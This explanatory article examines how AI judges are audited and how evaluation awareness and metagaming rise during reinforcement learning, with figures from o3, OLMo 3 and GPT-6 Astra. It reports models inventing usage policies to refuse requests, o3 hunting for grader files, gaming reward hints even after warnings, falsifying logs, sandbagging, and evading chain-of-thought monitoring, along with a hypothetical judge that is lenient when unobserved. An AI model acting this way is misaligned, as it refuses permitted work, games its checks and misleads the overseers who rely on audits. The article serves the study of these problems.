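# Rising evaluation awareness during reinforcement learning and the testing of AI judges

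## What is an AI judge, and how is its trustworthiness tested?

An AI judge is a language model that grades, compares or approves the output of another model. Its operator gives it a prompt containing the grading criteria and the text to be graded, and it returns a score or a verdict. Developers test such judges by slipping in items whose correct verdict they already know and counting the mistakes. This test assumes that the judge treats the planted items like all the others. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some reason to doubt that assumption. The written reasoning of language models increasingly includes remarks that they seem to be in a test, and these remarks can become more common during the kind of training that developers use to improve models' reasoning. If a judge recognises the planted items, its accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest of its work.

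### What judges are for, and what a bad one costs

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. Strong judges have agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Judges also have known biases. Some favour whichever answer comes first, and some favour their own writing.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of AI judges. During training, a judge's preferences can provide the signal a model learns from. After deployment, a judge can pick the best of several draft answers. In evaluation, a judge replaces the people who would otherwise read thousands of outputs. Safety testing relies heavily on this last use. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) points out that if judges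 respond to anything besides the text they are judging, systems they certify as safe may be unsafe.

The damage from a flawed judge is easiest to see in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores too highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold-standard" judge, then used the small judges to train other models. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trained models earned ever higher marks from their own judge while the gold-standard judge marked them down. With reasoning judges, which write out a chain of thought (working text before the final answer), the gold-standard marks rose too, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the high-scoring models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy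 that forbade it, and append a note praising the refusal. One small model trained this way beat its baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used a different judge.

Ordinary accuracy checks did little to reveal how differently the judges would affect training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, yet their effects in training were quite different. These judges made unintentional errors, but a judge that was deliberately biased in the same way would do similar harm, and would be harder to catch if it judged without bias during checks.

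### How reinforcement learning produces a judge

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a final result that someone can check, and ignores how the model got there. It suits mathematics because answers are right or wrong. It seems less suited to judging, because there is no answer key for which of two essays is better. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) addressed this problem by creating an answer key. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

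Their method starts with a real user's question and a good answer to it. A language model rewrites the question slightly and answers the rewritten version. This second answer is fluent and on topic, but it is known to be the worse of the two because it answers a different question. In one example, the original question makes three claims about the positions of a table, a bag and a box, and asks whether they can all be true. The correct answer is no. The claims in the rewritten puzzle are consistent, so its answer is "possible", which is wrong for the original question. About 17,000 training pairs came from user questions. Another 5,000 came from mathematics problems, where the worse answer is one that doesn't match the known solution.

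Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict for A or B. It makes five separate attempts.
2. Each attempt earns 1 if the verdict matches the key and 0 if it does not.
3. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. If three of five attempts are right, the mean is 0.6, each correct attempt gets about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22.
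4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that text from the attempts with positive advantage becomes more likely, and text from the others less likely.

To reduce the judge's bias towards one position, Whitehouse and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders. In one variant, they rewarded the judge only if it picked the right answer both times. For an 8-billion-parameter judge on one benchmark, this cut the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. The untrained model's verdicts had flipped 44.1% of the time.

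The scheme does not score the reasoning, but training still shapes it because the adjustment in step 4 covers both the reasoning and the verdict. A careful comparison of the two answers is rewarded when the verdict is right, but a guess about how the test-maker built the pair would be rewarded too if it led to the same verdict. The reward also requires that someone has fixed the correct answer in advance, which is rarely true of the cases a judge handles in everyday use.

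The method works well by the usual measures. The best 32-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 76.8% on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answer pairs whose correctness can be checked, compared with 66.5% for the model it was trained from. In follow-up work, Whitehouse and colleagues have used J1 to supply the rewards for training other models, so any fault in such a judge can affect those models too.

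JudgeLRM, from the National University of Singapore, uses a more elaborate reward. The judge gives each of two answers a score from 1 to 10, and Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, add up four components:

| What the judge does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the required format | 1.0, with penalties down to −1.0 |
| Ranks the two answers correctly | 2.0, or −1.5 if wrong |
| Matches the reference scores | 1.0 if exact, 0.6 if close and correctly ranked |
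| Separates the scores at least as widely as the reference, with the right ranking | 0.2 |

If the reference scores are 8 and 5, a judge that answers 8 and 5 receives a reward of 4.2, one that answers 9 and 5 receives 3.8, and one that answers 5 and 8 receives −0.5. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, produced the reference scores in the training data, so a "correct" verdict is one that agrees with GPT-4. As with J1, the content of the reasoning does not affect the reward; the format component only requires the reasoning to be between the right tags.

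Many AI judges are general reasoning models that have been given a rubric but never trained as judges. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used Anthropic's Opus 5 this way to rate how openly other models voiced suspicion of a test, and compared its ratings with one researcher's on 65 transcripts. The correlation was 0.815 when the judge rated only that quality and 0.763 when it rated about forty qualities at once. General reasoning models have usually had outcome-based reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so the concern about recognising tests applies to them too.

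### Audit items, honeypots and live items

Take an invented case: a pharmacy chain has a judge that screens its chatbot's replies before customers see them.

An audit item is a test case with a known correct verdict, used to measure the judge's accuracy. For example, a staff pharmacist writes a reply telling a healthy adult to take up to eight grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum, and records that the judge should reject it.

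A honeypot item is an audit item that tempts the judge to give the wrong verdict. The pharmacist reuses the paracetamol reply but adds to the prompt that one more rejection will get the chatbot shut down and that nobody will read the judge's reasoning. The right verdict is still to reject. Approval would suggest that something other than the reply's quality influenced the verdict.

A live item is part of the judge's real work, and nobody has an answer key for it. For example, a customer asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot drafts a reply that is sent once the judge approves it.

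The audit-live gap is the judge's accuracy on audit items minus its accuracy on comparable live items. If the pharmacy's judge gets 97% of audit items right and 91% of live ones, the gap is six percentage points. Measuring accuracy on audit items takes little work, but measuring it on live items requires a pharmacist to grade a sample of live replies by hand. The items must be comparable because live questions may be harder, in which case a gap would appear even if the judge could not tell audit items from live ones.

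To audit a judge, Gupta and colleagues assembled safe answers and stock refusals that it should always pass, openly harmful answers that it should always fail, and deliberately ambiguous answers in between. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) shows judges pairs of identical answers, where any preference is an error, alongside pairs with a declared winner.

A good test result can mislead even when the judge doesn't recognize that it is being tested. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separates reliability from validity. The judges it examined scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict steady when only irrelevant features changed, but only 0.319 for responding when the substance changed. A method that read only the surface form of the answers also reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets. A judge can therefore agree with the answer key fairly often for the wrong reasons.

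### What it means for a model to notice a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures it by showing a model the record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues distinguish this ability from the propensity to raise the question unprompted and act on the answer, which they did not measure. The distinction matters for AI judges because a judge that can spot planted items when asked may never look for them on its own.

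Verbalized evaluation awareness is evaluation awareness that a model states in its chain of thought. Li and colleagues recount an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was asked to find a sentence buried in a long document. The model speculated that someone had put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Researchers usually use a second model to count such remarks. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), for instance, uses a scale of 0 for no sign, 1 for a passing suspicion and 2 for an explicit statement that the situation is a test.

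Counts of this kind give only a lower bound. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without revealing it in their reasoning. A rising count may also mean that a model more often mentions tests it could already detect.

Metagaming is a broader idea. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. In one of the paper's examples, a model with an impossible coding task reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work, and whether they would catch its workaround. The model's guesses need not be correct to count as metagaming. A judge that reasoned about which verdict its grader would mark as correct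 would be metagaming even if it believed the item was live.

### The four conditions

For reinforcement learning to turn a clean audit record into false comfort, four things must all be true.

1. The training raises the judge's awareness of tests. In part of the training of OpenAI's o3, remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6% on such tests. But o3 was not being trained as a judge.
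2. The judge can tell audit items from live ones. General suspicion is not enough. A judge that took every item for a test would grade them all alike, and its audit score would carry over to live work.
3. Recognition changes the verdict. A judge could remark that an item looks planted and then grade it exactly as it would have anyway.
4. The change escapes notice. A pharmacist who re-graded live replies might find it, and so might someone reading the chain of thought, if the judge wrote its suspicion down.

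If any one of these does not hold, this particular worry does not apply, though others may. For example, a judge might have learned to recognise tests from its original training text rather than from reinforcement learning. Its audit record would be just as misleading, but more reinforcement learning would not necessarily make the problem worse.

Condition 3 also covers two different judges. One is honest but takes more care when it suspects a test, rereading the reply and checking the dose twice. The other can see that a live reply is bad but approves it because it expects no check. There is some reason to expect the first judge's extra care to help. Liu and colleagues trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at different lengths, and agreement with the gold-standard judge rose from 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) to 89.3 with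 about 980.

The audit-live gap alone isn't enough to tell whether a judge is careless or lenient on live work. Suppose the pharmacy's judge grades 1,000 live replies, of which 100 are unsafe, and makes 70 mistakes, for an accuracy of 93%. If it is careless and errs at the same rate on safe and unsafe replies, it approves 7 unsafe replies and blocks 63 safe ones. If it is lenient when unobserved, all 70 mistakes could be unsafe replies that reach customers. The pharmacy could probably improve the careless judge by making it reason at length on every item, but more reasoning would do little for a judge that had already spotted the problem and approved the reply anyway.

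## How much does evaluation awareness rise during reinforcement learning?

The best-documented rise is in OpenAI's o3, where remarks about being in an alignment test became about ten times as common during one part of its training. Open models show smaller increases during reinforcement learning, mostly by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. In some models, other kinds of training contribute as much or more. Nearly all of these figures depend heavily on how researchers word the instructions for the model that counts the remarks.

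### The o3 training run

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 paper from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, tracks o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning that trained its capabilities, before safety training began. Researchers ran early and late checkpoints (saved copies of the model) through Apollo's alignment tests. In one test, the model records readings that exceed a limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it gets an impossible software task and can falsely claim success when it submits the work. On tests like these, the share of responses that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stretch of training contained no alignment tests, so the model can't have picked up the habit by practising on them.

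Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo, had presented the same figures the previous November in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Hobbhahn first saw unprompted remarks of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The late o3 checkpoint also regularly searched its working files for the script that would grade it, looking for names such as grader.py, and speculated about a second, hidden evaluation behind the one in its instructions.

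Remarks about alignment tests appeared only on alignment tests and stayed at zero throughout on OpenAI's capability tests, which consist of hard engineering tasks. Metagaming, the broader habit of reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, increased on both. Most audit items for judges are plain grading tasks, with nothing to suggest a test of honesty. If a judge behaves like o3, it may never write that such an item is an alignment test, but it may reason more and more about which verdict the answer key contains. Someone who searches its reasoning only for remarks about tests would miss that. Honeypot items look more like Apollo's scenarios, so a judge seems more likely to state its suspicion there.

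Incentives also made a difference. In one scenario, OpenAI told the model that it was in an evaluation and asked it a set of questions. In the standard version, a score above a threshold blocked deployment, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose (known as sandbagging). In a reversed version, a score below the threshold blocked deployment. Under a wide range of definitions, evaluation awareness rose significantly over training in the standard version but not in the reversed one. So in the pharmacy example, an item that threatens the chatbot with shutdown might prompt reasoning about the test even if a plain item with the same paracetamol error does not. The pharmacist couldn't infer much about the honeypots from a low rate of such reasoning on plain items.

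In the log-falsification test, metagaming rose steadily over training while the amount of reasoning per response stayed roughly constant. This counts against the explanation that metagaming rises because reinforcement learning makes models write more, and longer reasoning contains more of everything.

Reasoning does seem to help models notice tests, though. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compares "thinking" and ordinary versions of three open models on 240 prompts, all with an instruction saying the model is helping a real user. The thinking versions showed more evaluation awareness, by 9.3% to 30.8%. They noticed details such as an unusually structured specification, which the ordinary versions accepted as plausible. But the two versions of each model also differ in their training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning at length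 from the effect of learning to reason.

The o3 checkpoints did not get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when researchers asked them directly. OpenAI suggests that training may have changed how readily the model brings up testing, rather than its ability to detect tests. Li and colleagues drew the same distinction in *EvalDetectBench*. If the same is true of judges, reinforcement learning could raise their evaluation awareness just by making them use an ability they already have.

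OpenAI has also seen metagaming rise in more recent runs, so it does not regard this run as a one-off. Reasoning about rewards also increased when OpenAI gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though OpenAI has not studied that case in depth.

### What happened to it after alignment training

Before release, o3 also went through alignment training. OpenAI compared metagaming in the late checkpoint with metagaming in the released model, and the change varied widely between tests:

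| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging, standard version | 23.5% | 54.5% |

OpenAI is cautious about the fall on the log-falsification test, even though the model also almost stopped falsifying logs. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write its metagaming down, and OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which. An operator would face the same uncertainty if a judge's reasoning no longer mentioned grading after further training.

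Removing the remarks from the training data may not help much either. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to scheme, after filtering out example responses that mentioned being in an evaluation. Awareness still rose over a very short training run. Hobbhahn also reported that some of this anti-scheming training at least doubled stated awareness, so alignment training can itself add to the problem.

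OpenAI found very little metagaming in real use. Its researchers flagged and manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness that the model was in deployment. The tests deliberately create situations where oversight matters, and such situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so the gap between these rates and the 58.3% on the impossible coding task isn't good evidence that models can tell tests from real work. A fair comparison would need live tasks that resemble the tests.

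### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

Outsiders can't examine o3's checkpoints, but they can examine those of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has released copies from every stage of training. After pretraining on a large body of text, OLMo 3 goes through three further stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected.
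3. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the outcome-based kind.

The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that stated evaluation awareness roughly doubled between OLMo 3 and its successor, OLMo 3.1. The two models share the same training data and differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR.

In June 2026, researchers followed up by tracing the 32-billion-parameter model stage by stage. At each checkpoint, they sampled eight responses to each of 444 prompts, 3,552 in total. The prompts came from five safety benchmarks and were mostly harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A second model read each chain of thought and had to either quote a passage showing awareness of a test or return nothing.

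Evaluation awareness was negligible during pretraining, appearing in about 1.2% of readable chains of thought at the last checkpoint sampled. It was high throughout SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and rose again during RLVR. Across ten RLVR checkpoints, from step 50 to step 2,300, the rate grew by about 1.5 times on average. It grew by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, a benchmark with realistic, detailed prompts, although it also started with the lowest rates. The rate rose and fell similarly across the five benchmarks, which suggests a general change in the model rather than a reaction to one set of prompts.

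The training data explains the SFT result, because OLMo 3 was learning to imitate responses that already contained remarks about a test. Many of these responses came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Among 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data, 21% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained such remarks. Nobody could check the RLVR stage in the same way, because the institute has not released the responses the model produced during it.

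Readers raised objections that affect how far to trust the curve. The pretraining measurements ended near 1%, yet the base model at the start of the SFT curve scored about 15%. One commenter tested checkpoints in between and found that most of the jump came from a late phase of pretraining that teaches the model to handle long documents. So some of the awareness that SFT appears to create was there before SFT began. An old note in the project's files also seemed to describe a change of grading model between stages, which could have caused some of the jump. The researchers replied that the note was out of date and that they had used the same grader throughout.

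The other objection concerns DPO. The researchers had found remarks about tests in 8% of the chosen responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones. They suggested that DPO lowered awareness because 8% is still well below the 21% in the SFT data. But DPO rewards the difference between chosen and rejected responses, and a commenter worked out what this implies in a simplified case. Suppose that each response either contains a remark or doesn't, and that chosen and rejected responses are independent. DPO's objective is then best satisfied when

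new odds = old odds × (chosen odds / rejected odds)^(1/β)

The odds of a remark are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With rates of 8% and 1.6%, the ratio in brackets is about 5.3, which is more than 1, so DPO should have made remarks more common whatever the rate in the SFT data. The real data are messier, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and DPO acts on whole responses rather than single remarks. Still, the objection seems a fair test of the explanation, and it leaves the fall after DPO unexplained.

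A second analysis of OLMo 3 gives reason to doubt that the fall after DPO is general. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they believe to be false. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with any sign of awareness rose at every stage, from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% after RLVR. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 3.7% after SFT to 2.5% after DPO, then rose to 3.2% after RLVR. That rise is about 22 responses in 3,000 and could well be chance.

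In both traces, SFT raises stated awareness and RLVR raises it further in the larger model. The effect of DPO seems to depend on the prompts, the grader or both.

### Where reinforcement learning is not the main source

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of evaluation awareness arising outside capabilities training. Hobbhahn's understanding was that its awareness came mostly from alignment fine-tuning, whereas o3's came from capabilities training, and that the two might be different forms of awareness. Anthropic found that one set of artificial honeypots it used to test Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled material from the model's training. On that set, stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. Training a judge on honeypots and then auditing it with similar ones would be an analogous mistake, because the judge would have had direct practice at recognising them,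 whether or not its general awareness had risen.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5's stated awareness also increased over training and ended at a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's, even though the training procedure was different. Hobbhahn took this, together with the filtering experiment, as a sign that awareness rises by default for any developer that trains with reinforcement learning. The evidence is suggestive, but it came from three developers' models at most, and several of the cases also involved alignment training.

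Stated evaluation awareness is rare in some models that have had a great deal of reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* examined leading models from several companies in eight settings, including customer service, sales and email, where a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. The measured rate of stated awareness was extremely low, partly because most of these companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning or none of it. The everyday settings may also have looked less like tests than the o3 scenarios did.

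The same work compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before training for reasoning and one from after. The later model in each pair more often mentioned how its work would be scored, for instance by noting that it could earn a high score without knowing what the task was. The researchers could not tell whether the later models thought about scoring more or merely wrote down thoughts that the earlier models left unstated.

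### What a classifier can and cannot count

A classifier that reads chains of thought can count explicit statements fairly well. If a model writes that a prompt looks like a test of its honesty, most graders will flag it. The trouble starts with everything less explicit, and Heidari and colleagues show how large the trouble is. They scored the same responses twice with the same grading model, GPT-5.4, using two different prompts. The strict prompt defined four levels of awareness, counted only reasoning tied to evaluation or observation, and told the grader to choose the lower level when in doubt. The loose prompt simply asked for a score from 0 to 100. The table gives the share of responses that scored above zero:

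| OLMo 3 stage | 7B, strict | 7B, loose | 32B, strict | 32B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 66.8% | 3.4% | 63.9% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 56.7% |
| After RLVR | 3.2% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 59.8% |

The prompt changes the curve's shape as well as its height. For the larger model, the curve climbs steadily with the strict prompt, but with the loose prompt it rises, falls after DPO and recovers slightly, much like the June trace. Agreement between the two prompts on which responses showed awareness was at best slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, never exceeded 0.09.

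Most of the extra responses that the loose prompt flagged had nothing to do with tests. In one, a model was playing a customer-service agent told to describe a technical fault as scheduled maintenance. It reasoned about how to follow the instructions and apologise to the customer. This response scored 0 under the strict prompt and 98 under the loose one. The strict prompt looks much better, but its figures are uncertain, because almost all the responses it flagged from the final 32-billion-parameter model were at the lowest level, "weak or ambiguous", and the researchers did not check the grader against human readers.

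Judges would be an especially hard case for such a classifier because their job is to reason about criteria, scores and what counts as a correct answer. The pharmacy's judge is doing its job when it writes that a reply "should fail under criterion 3", but it has noticed a test if it writes that a reply "is probably here to see whether I catch the dose". A loose classifier could count both as evaluation awareness, and a strict one could miss a judge that reasons about its own grader in ordinary grading terms.

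Changing vocabulary also made evaluation awareness harder to measure in o3. Over training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or rewarding it from outside the scenario. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", and generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms. A classifier with a fixed list of phrases would have undercounted evaluation awareness more at the late checkpoint than at the early one, and so understated the rise.

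A model that suspects a test may suspect either the user or the developer. Some of the remarks in the June trace of OLMo 3 were guesses that a user was probing the AI's boundaries. That is a reasonable suspicion when a user requests something harmful, and it differs from suspecting that a developer has staged the whole situation. In its reasoning, o3 also sometimes referred to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" as if they were the same thing. By the end of the run, OpenAI found it difficult in some scenarios to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test, which is one reason to measure metagaming instead of evaluation awareness.

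Since a classifier of this kind misses unstated awareness, Heidari and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. At the best layer of each of six open models, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. But the probe's output for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for a randomly chosen direction in the model's activity. The probe may have picked up differences of style and subject between the two sets of prompts, so these results don't establish that the models recognized the tests without saying so. Even so, if a judge doesn't mention a test when it grades an item, that is only weak evidence that it took the item as real.

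The internal direction that the probe used to separate tests from conversations was almost identical after SFT, DPO and RLVR, even though the larger model's stated awareness nearly doubled over the same period. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that reinforcement learning changes how readily a model mentions being tested more than how well it can recognize a test.

### Levels in the newest models

Developers report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness significantly more than earlier models did. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, had significant rates of both evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, and did not always state either.

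*Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that comments about being in a test were about 30% more common in the earlier Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, not to a large change in its reasoning about tests. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

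Evaluation awareness has mostly risen across OpenAI's recent models. Forkast, a news site, reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol showed more metagaming than GPT-5.5 on both evaluation and training tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Sol with its successor, Astra, on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Each model took over a past conversation at its final turn, while another language model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%.

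The rate in the original conversations was only 0.76%, but a mixture of models produced them, so the difference does not cleanly measure how Astra reacts to a simulation. OpenAI preferred another check, in which Sol saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side and had to pick the real one. Sol picked Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart. The simulation was good but not perfect, so some of Astra's suspicion may have been justified. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable because both models faced the same tasks in the same kind of simulation.

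Stated awareness was far more common on tests designed to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's responses at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour on these tests was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

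None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because successive models also differ in size, data and alignment training. The card's most relevant finding on that effect is that Astra's stated metagaming, like Sol's, rose only slightly over training, by an amount that varied between datasets. This change was much smaller than the one between the o3 checkpoints. However, it was measured on training tasks rather than alignment tests, and o3's remarks about alignment tests had never appeared on its engineering tasks.

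A slight rise in stated metagaming may also understate the actual rise. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol, sometimes nearly empty ones, and has much more control over what they contain. OpenAI tested this control by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, a trend OpenAI had not seen in previous models and could not yet explain.

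OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that both trends continued. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. The counts don't establish his prediction, but the method behind them is becoming less reliable as the models improve, and it probably undercounts evaluation awareness.

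## Why would rewarding outcomes make a model think about its graders?

As OpenAI trained o3 to get results, o3 reasoned more and more about who or what was grading its work. The best-supported explanation is that guessing what a grader wants raises reward on many tasks, so training that rewards only results also strengthens the guessing. Imperfect automatic checkers may further encourage this habit, which probably originates in text that models are trained on before reinforcement learning. Thinking about graders doesn't necessarily make a model's ungraded work worse, but if every rewarded episode is graded, the reward does nothing to keep that work from getting worse.

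### How reinforcement learning spreads a habit

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* treats reinforcement learning as a selection process that strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to rewarded behaviour. GRPO, the algorithm used to train J1, also strengthens passages in a successful attempt that had nothing to do with its success.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this as a formula for how strongly one batch of GRPO training pushes a model towards a behaviour:

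push = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. Suppose a judge speculates about how the test-maker built a pair of answers in 10% of its attempts, and picks the right answer in 70% of those attempts and 60% of the others. Then Ā is about 0.18 and π × Ā is about 0.018. If only 1% of attempts contained the speculation, the product would be about a ninth as large, and at 50% it would be nearly three times as large. A useful habit therefore spreads slowly while it is rare, and then faster. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

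Beam's developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was a fair guide to its frequency afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Their predictions improved when they also accounted for how much reward the behaviour earned.

Training can also make a habit more common without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a very small simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Some actions also had an extra trait, and the experiments varied how strongly that trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones. If no action had the trait at the start, it never appeared.

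So remarks about tests could become more common just because careful reasoning tends to contain them. The counts from o3 and OLMo 3 can't rule this out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises better evidence from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit for reward and ones that were hard to exploit. This difference grew over training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Suppressing part of a network can disturb other things too, but the result suggests that thinking about the grader helped this model earn reward.

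### Why varied training may favour guessing about graders

Working out what a grader will accept helps a model on nearly every training task, whereas most tricks it learns work on only a few. For this reason, OpenAI suspects that large amounts of reinforcement learning will tend to produce metagaming in any sufficiently capable model.

In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the separate training pressures making a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to compare explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

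Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 episodes, split evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one of them can be reinforced up to 1,000 times, but with 1,000 kinds, it can be reinforced at most 10 times. A habit of guessing what the grader will reward can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The essay offers this as a hypothesis about real training.

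This pressure should have been weak in J1, an AI judge trained on only one kind of task. It should be much stronger in the general reasoning models that many operators use as judges, because their developers train them on many kinds of problems.

### Whose preferences does the model follow?

A model that thinks about its grader might still put its user first. OpenAI and Apollo have evidence that o3 became less likely to put its user first as its capabilities training went on.

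*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, gives one example. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained an apparently stray block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4.

Researchers also used a toy environment of this kind to compare checkpoints. The late checkpoint followed the hint about reward more often than the early one or the released o3 did. This held when they renamed the reward field or reworded the instructions. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the model decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. The model still sometimes exploited the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that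 humans would review its reasoning. In some cases it convinced itself that the warning was a bluff. Telling a judge that audits are frequent may therefore improve its honesty less than an operator hopes.

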